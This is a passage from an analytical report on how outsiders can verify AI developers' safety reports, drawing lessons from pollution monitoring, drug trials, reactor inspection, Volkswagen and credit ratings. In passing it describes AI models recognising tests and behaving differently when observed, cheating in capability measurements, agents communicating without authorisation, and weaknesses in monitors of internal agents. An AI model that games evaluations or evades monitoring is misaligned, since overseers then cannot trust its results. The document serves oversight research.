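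The average gap of 1.6% is small, but the gap was over 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. People seem to have responded to the monitoring schedule mostly when a bad reading would have mattered. If developers behave the same way, their routine reports could be fairly representative while the reports written close to a danger threshold are not.

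Local governments may have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. Zou points out that these factories usually run at only about 60% of capacity and can easily move production to another day, whereas a coal power station cannot cheaply shut down for one day in six. Similarly, an AI developer could tidy up its safeguards for a known date much more easily than it could change what its models can do.

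Near sites that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou infers that doubling the frequency might greatly reduce the problem. However, the schedules were not assigned at random, since the EPA often monitors more polluted areas more frequently. Zou also still found a response at some of the sites that ran every third day. The comparison provides little evidence about publishing Risk Reports every three months instead of every six, because a factory that cuts production every third day loses a great deal of output, while a developer could tidy up before each report, four times a year, and lose very little.

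Zou doubts that a random schedule would work well for filter-based monitors, because local governments need notice to prepare the filters and might pass the dates on. He prefers equipment that measures continuously. AI companies are better placed than county governments to monitor continuously, because software can record nearly everything a model does. But this requires logging to stay on, and it was turned off on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

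Missing records can be evidence. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether local governments switch off their own air monitors when they expect bad air. They compared the dates of monitor shutdowns with the dates of pollution alerts, which the same governments issue based on their own forecasts. Chance breakdowns should not be more common during alerts. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor could apply the same test to an AI developer by checking whether gaps in its logs coincide with risky experiments. The developer would have to keep a reliable list of the gaps.

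Zou's study depended on a satellite that the polluters did not control. Outsiders can similarly test public AI models on any day they like, but they have no comparable check on a model that a company uses only internally.

### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that determine whether doctors prescribe their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence on whether this funding affects the findings. It is a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical research with strict rules for finding and grading studies, and covers 75 papers that each compare industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

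| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given |

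Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have a favourable result (risk ratio 1.27). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms, which is the closest to AI safety testing, is too limited to support a conclusion, and its interval is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on three standard measures of quality, which were how well they randomised patients, kept track of them and reported all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers conclude that industry sponsorship causes a bias that standard checklists do not detect.

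Some of the bias probably enters before a trial begins. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), a press release about the review, mentions how the question is framed and how the study is designed as ways for a sponsor to influence the outcome. For instance, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. The comparison would be unfair even if the company ran the trial impeccably and reported every result. Weak elicitation can bias a test of dangerous capabilities in much the same way.

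The press release also quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, as saying that it provides "definitive evidence" of bias from industry funding. That is stronger than the review's own grades of the evidence, which are moderate for results and low for conclusions. Sponsorship was also not assigned at random. Companies may choose to sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would do better even in a fair test. This could explain part of the difference in results, but it would not so easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

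The summary of Anthropic's staff survey was more reassuring than the answers behind it. That mismatch is a reason for readers of any self-evaluation to give more weight to its data than to its summary.

Trial registration was meant to deal with a different weakness, selective reporting. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state which outcomes they will measure. Outsiders can then notice if the sponsor never publishes the trial or reports a different outcome from the one it registered. In the persuasion game described earlier, this is like the buyer knowing how many pieces of data the salesman has. Registering AI safety tests in advance could let outsiders notice missing or changed results in the same way.

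A register would show that a company had planned an unfair comparison, but someone would still have to recognise it as unfair. This limitation matters in AI because developers can run a test in an afternoon and repeat it many times before deciding what to register, whereas a drug company cannot secretly rehearse a trial on thousands of patients at such low cost. An AI register would therefore need to cover exploratory runs or rely on logs that the developer cannot edit.

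Medicine also has many independently funded trials to compare with the sponsored ones. Lundh and colleagues could not have detected the bias without them, because the sponsored studies looked sound on their own. For the most capable internal AI models, almost all the evidence comes from the developer.

### Reactor indicators and the inspectors who check them

American nuclear power stations have the reporting system most like scheduled AI safety reporting. Every three months, operators send the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 17 performance indicators for each reactor. The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page lists them, including the number of unplanned scrams (sudden shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation, the amount of coolant leaked, the availability of emergency power and staff performance in emergency drills.

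Operators submit the indicators voluntarily, but federal rules require any information they give the NRC to be complete and accurate. Inspectors then compare the indicators with other records. When an operator reports an indicator for the first time, inspectors should check all the data behind it, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2025). After that they check samples of the data, and they may also watch staff collect it, for instance when staff draw a coolant sample. If an operator uses an engineering analysis to justify leaving a failed safety system out of its count, the inspector should check that the analysis's assumptions are valid.

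The table lists four indicators and the records inspectors use to check them. The last column gives similar things an AI developer could count. None of the three schedules for AI reports requires such counts.

| Reactor indicator | What inspectors compare it with | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | Separate reports on each event, and the number of hours run | Unauthorised actions per million tasks by internal agents |
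| Availability of emergency power | Samples of the records of planned and unplanned outages | Hours for which a misuse filter or monitor was off |
| Participation in emergency drills | Attendance records | Share of key staff who have practised shutting down a misbehaving agent |
| Unplanned radiation exposures | Records of people leaving controlled areas | Flagged transcripts that nobody read within a set time |

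If a rule had required Anthropic to report how many hours its biological-weapons filters were off, someone might have noticed the problem in less than eleven months, because somebody would have had to check whether the filters were running. An inspector could then have tested the reported figure by sending a few prohibited requests to each platform.

The NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst, using public numerical thresholds. On one indicator, for example, a score below 90% is white and a score below 70% is yellow. For security indicators, the NRC tells the public only whether the result is green or worse than green, to avoid helping attackers. AI developers redact details for the same reason, but readers of a redacted Risk Report usually have no inspector's verdict to rely on instead.

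The NRC combines the colours with its inspectors' own findings in a five-column table called the Action Matrix. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that has followed the system since its pilot stage, explains that a reactor goes in the first column when all its indicators and findings are in the expected range. Worse results move it to the right and bring closer oversight. For 2022, the NRC put 87 of 93 reactors in the top category and the other six in the next one, "Regulatory Response", according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*.

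Quarterly figures make it harder for reactor operators to dismiss criticism as out of date. The NRC used to grade reactors every 18 to 24 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* recounts that when the NRC criticised an operator for something that had happened nearly two years before, the operator could reply that the problem was long gone. Quarterly figures can also give an early warning. The group's *Reactor Oversight Process* gives the example of the Salem Unit 2 reactor in New Jersey, where a fourth unplanned scram turned the indicator white in the second quarter of 2016.

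Such warnings are rare. In 2005, 0.34% of the indicators were worse than green. NRC staff wrote at the time that they and some members of the public were increasingly concerned about whether the indicators could help identify declining performance. In another paper, the staff reported that many people surveyed thought the indicators were ineffective at finding significant problems. These complaints are about 20 years old, and the NRC has since revised the indicators.

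A long run of green ratings can mean that the reactors are safe, that the thresholds are too lenient, or that operators have learned to manage whatever the NRC counts. NRC staff also credited the indicators with improving performance in some areas by focusing operators' attention. If they are right, a measure may become less useful for telling good reactors from bad ones because every operator has improved on it. The NRC does not have to decide between these explanations from the indicators alone, because its inspectors look for other problems themselves. No comparable inspection programme supports California's quarterly AI summaries.

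These industries differ from AI most in what they can measure. Nuclear operators can count unexpected reactor shutdowns, and two laboratories can agree on how much pollution a wastewater sample contains. Nobody has an agreed unit for how likely a model is to pursue hidden aims, or how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Even quantities that seem simple can depend on contested choices, such as how METR counted cheating when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

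NRC-style inspection would therefore suit some parts of an AI safety report much better than others. Inspectors could verify how long a filter was off, how many incidents occurred, when staff learned of them and whether the developer copied a test score correctly. They could not verify in the same way that misalignment risk is "low", because no record exists that would establish this.

### Volkswagen and the credit-rating agencies

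Two well-known scandals show how a report can fail even when an official test or an outside judge supports it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced the car's pollution during the test. The readings were accurate, and a second laboratory repeating the test would have got similar ones, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road, where researchers with portable equipment later measured far higher emissions. Zou sees the same pattern in his air-quality data, where pollution was below its normal level only while someone was measuring it.

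Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so an honest company could have avoided the problem. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the developer intending it, and the developer can then report invalid results in good faith. The remedy in both cases is to measure behaviour in ordinary use, as road tests do for cars. OpenAI did a version of this when it compared its forecasts with real rates of misbehaviour after release, although it took the measurements itself.

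Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating, much as factories in Gujarat paid for their audits. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades.

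The second finding suggests that separating the people who judge from the people who deal with clients can help even within one company. An AI developer could similarly separate its internal critics and publish their disagreements with the main report, as Anthropic did when it released an internal review of its pilot sabotage report. But the rating agency had two teams with access to the same information and still sold the less accurate judgement, so better internal evidence helps outsiders little if the company can choose which version they see.

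As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any industry. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients, but companies kept choosing and paying their own auditors. A company can also influence an evaluator without paying it. An evaluator such as METR needs the company's permission to see its internal models, and could lose that access.

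## How third-party verification is arranged: access, payment and legal force

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. In November OpenAI agreed to let in researchers from four outside organisations on narrower terms. Both companies did this voluntarily. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028.

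The value of third-party verification depends on what the verifiers do, who chose and pays them, what they may publish, and whether anyone can act on what they find.

### What each kind of check can establish

An outsider who reruns a developer's test mainly checks whether the reported result is accurate. An outsider who writes new tests may also find weaknesses that the developer's tests missed, if the developer has not prepared the model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the outside evaluator's prompts, so it cannot train a model on them.

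A reviewer checks whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is doing this for the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. As with METR's reviews, the reviewer will usually miss anything the developer left out of the report.

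A compliance audit compares what a company did with what its policy or the law required. An auditor can establish with reasonable confidence whether a report came out on time, whether the board received it and whether a promised filter was running, but a company can comply fully with a weak policy.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its records and staff. They have the best chance of finding omissions and of noticing changes between scheduled reports. Shorter visits can also help. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities that they could not have found by reading a finished report.

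Anthropic's disabled biological-weapons filters show how these kinds of review differ. Rerunning the company's published tests would not have exposed the fault. A reviewer of the February report would probably have missed it too, because the report did not cover the contractor platforms. A compliance auditor would have found it only by checking those platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked. An embedded evaluator could have listed every way people reach the models and tested each one, but might not have thought to do so either.

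### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels reflect how much of the company the auditors examine and how much they have to take on trust. The illustrative examples in the third column below are not part of the proposal.

| Level | What auditors can assess | How they might check that a filter was on | Status in January 2026 |
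|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on the company's information | Ask the company and read the logs it supplies | Peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Choose the platforms and dates, then inspect the settings and logs directly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
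| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Watch every platform with the auditors' own tools | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, while ruling out significant deception by the company | Also establish that there is no hidden platform and that nobody has faked the logs | Not yet feasible |

If Brundage and colleagues are right about what is feasible, no audit available today can rule out serious deception by a determined company. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports had this limitation because METR usually could not check Anthropic's answers against the company's records. METR's embedded team may come closer to AAL-2 because it can look things up itself.

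Brundage and colleagues also think that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They recommend periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor for faster changes, such as altered settings. This monitoring is the part of the proposal most likely to have caught Anthropic's disabled filters early.

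Several contributors have a stake in more auditing. Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that advocates auditing, and others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers. Readers might therefore discount the paper's support for audits somewhat, but they have less reason to doubt the contributors' admission that the two highest levels are not yet possible.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

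Anthropic has to obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

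Anthropic itself therefore decides whether the first condition holds. METR has already questioned its judgement on the models covered by the August report. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it may not have to let an outsider check that conclusion.

Under the policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress meets the threshold if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, even if not all of it. METR's central estimates for October would therefore fit the definition. They do not establish that the threshold has been met, because they are very uncertain and Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

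The condition about redactions protects readers when Anthropic hides part of a report, but not when the company leaves something out of the full version. A report on a highly capable model could omit an important safeguard failure, contain no redactions and so need no external review.

The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice.

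Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned half its revenue from AI developers would not match that description, but it could still be reluctant to offend them.

Under the formal process, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may remove only what the law requires it to remove or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The review can come after the chief executive has approved the report, although Anthropic hopes eventually to have it finished before the board's own review. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report, which suggests that 30 days would be too short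 to comfortably complete a thorough review.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published on time and consulted the right people, but does not assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were sound. A favourable result would be good evidence that the company follows these procedures, but almost no evidence that its models are safe.

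### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, partly so that outsiders could check whether developers were really slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

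Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Its staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits.

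METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. This is an improvement on the earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can still redact what they write. A reader who learns that an "independent evaluator" examined an Anthropic model should therefore find out its tier.

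Infobae reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and is not legally required to keep it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably between the four organisations. The table draws on the agreements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

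| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
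| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These investigations are useful, and two address problems that scheduled reports handle badly. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. But Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

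In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees they may meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article draws the restrictions it describes largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

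Such a rule is defensible, since employees can be mistaken and OpenAI should have a chance to correct errors. But it could also suppress true information that is hard to document. Suppose an employee told Apollo about a warning that managers had ignored, like the one in May about models communicating without authorisation. If nobody had written the warning down, OpenAI could keep it out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to attest to something.

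### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and that this fear could lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety in private.

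OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them and regarded collaboration with independent safety organisations as a core part of its safety work.

The two accounts may overlap, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. Mowshowitz adds that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

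Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. That would make embedded assessments less useful, because documents alone are often not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

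METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would help only if employees also knew in advance what they could safely say. A developer could give them a written list of permitted topics and a promise not to punish good-faith disclosures to an approved evaluator. Without something like this, what employees disclose would depend mostly on how much risk they are willing to take.

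### Who pays the evaluators

METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. Most evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the channel that the field still needs "a viable business model".

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

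Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, so it may pass a test of financial independence, but a harsh evaluation could still harm a valuable partnership. Non-profits that cover their own costs avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the developer for access. A non-profit whose donors want it to work inside leading AI companies has a strong reason to keep that access.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Such work may make the models safer without giving the public much independent evidence that they are safe. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

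Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who heads the AI assurance company Schellman, also argues for stricter rules, including minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work. Accredited firms like hers would probably gain business from such rules, but her examples are sensible. A firm that helped design a company's controls should not judge them, and customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

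### What the law requires

The table compares the main public instruments with Anthropic's own policy.

| Instrument | Force | Role for outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law | None in the clause on periodic summaries, which the developer writes and files | The state receives the developer's account of its own assessments |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State law; audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 | Independent compliance audits, with published summaries | It comes late, and covers compliance rather than safety as a whole |
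| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act | External evaluators with "appropriate" access | The Code leaves "appropriate" undefined |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors or evaluators assess safeguards | It has no definition of a qualified or independent assessor |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary, and Anthropic can change it | External review in limited cases; a yearly check of procedures | Anthropic judges whether its models have crossed the threshold |

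Illinois' law is the firmest commitment to outside audits in the table. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research. AVERI endorsed the bill. From 2028, covered developers can no longer avoid an audit just by declining one. The audits will be only as demanding as the rules and policies that auditors check compliance with, so a developer whose policies promise little could still do well.

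The European Code leaves more to negotiation. It requires "appropriate" access but does not specify whether a developer must provide a model without its safeguards, or whether a week is long enough for an evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. Charnock and colleagues propose a common classification of access, which would at least let readers compare evaluations.

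Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Desai points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. OpenAI has said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Because the accord sets no minimum level of access, outsiders have little basis for arguing that the agreements are inadequate. Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access is more specific, but no law enforces it.

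Governments can also act without an audit law. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents and alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

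Lawsuits like this could make developers more careful about reassuring claims, because a false one may later cost them money. They could also make developers less willing to publish bad news that a prosecutor might quote. A law that required disclosure would reduce that reluctance, because developers could also be penalized for withholding bad news. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic or OpenAI cannot impose penalties. If a company ignores their findings, they can publish what the agreement allows and hope that someone else acts.

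### Whether verifiers should compete for clients

Under one proposal, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to certify that developers meet them. Developers who volunteered for certification would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance non-profit Fathom, supports a version of this plan. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out a similar one in 2023. Anthropic is one of the companies that such verifiers would examine.

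Supporters want specialists to establish the technical facts while elected governments make the political choices. Freedman thinks this would protect the facts from political pressure. Verifiers would also compete, which should encourage them to find better ways of measuring safety. The government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to ensure that its standards were met.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects competition to have the opposite effect. A developer wants certification quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that did more than the minimum would lose clients to one that did only the minimum. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which the government had also certified. A bank that did not get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to a more compliant one.

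Scholl doubts that the threat of losing a licence would change this. The rating agencies' mistakes took years to come to light, whereas turning away business would have hurt the agencies immediately. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. FTX's accountants faced a fine of just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

Customers might not demand strict verification either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could die in a fire. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it, so some customers may see a strict verifier mainly as a source of delay.

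Hadfield and Clark's version partly addresses these objections, because it allows a verifier to impose meaningful penalties on a developer without ending the relationship. Under Fathom's version, as Scholl describes it, a verifier could punish a developer only by withdrawing certification, and would then lose its income from that client.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, but they could still compete on accuracy, as the assigned pollution auditors did in Gujarat. An AI regulator could test verifiers on a mix of sound models and models with planted faults, and pay more to those that found the faults without reporting false ones.

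Such a scheme would have its own problems, since planted faults may not resemble real ones and there may be too few verifiers to assign. Scholl's argument is still much stronger against letting developers choose their verifier than against licensing itself. Brundage and colleagues want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. That would help with verifiers who do bad work, but would do less to reduce the pressure to please a paying client.

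### The costs of letting outsiders in

Thorough evaluation takes people and time, and both are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a specialist for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they first had two days on site, and two later visits brought the total to six days. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

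Chiodo worries that auditors who spend more time inside a company, with a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks, will become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A developer could limit this danger without losing what evaluators have learned about the company by keeping one team for a year or two while a second team checks a sample of its conclusions.

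Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators than with ordinary users. Transluce reported in August that when models thought they were talking to employees of AI companies, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working through an employee's account could get a slightly flattering picture of a model's behaviour. Evaluators can reduce this problem by repeating some of their tests from ordinary accounts.

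Confidentiality restricts what evaluators can see and what they can tell the public. To reassure companies, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and limits who knows what. As a result, fewer colleagues can check a sensitive conclusion before METR publishes it.

Every organisation with access to a developer's systems is another possible target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. A breach would be more serious at an evaluator with access to unreleased models from several competing companies. OpenAI plans to have its assessors work in a secure environment on its own premises, which should make theft harder but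 leaves OpenAI in control of their workplace.
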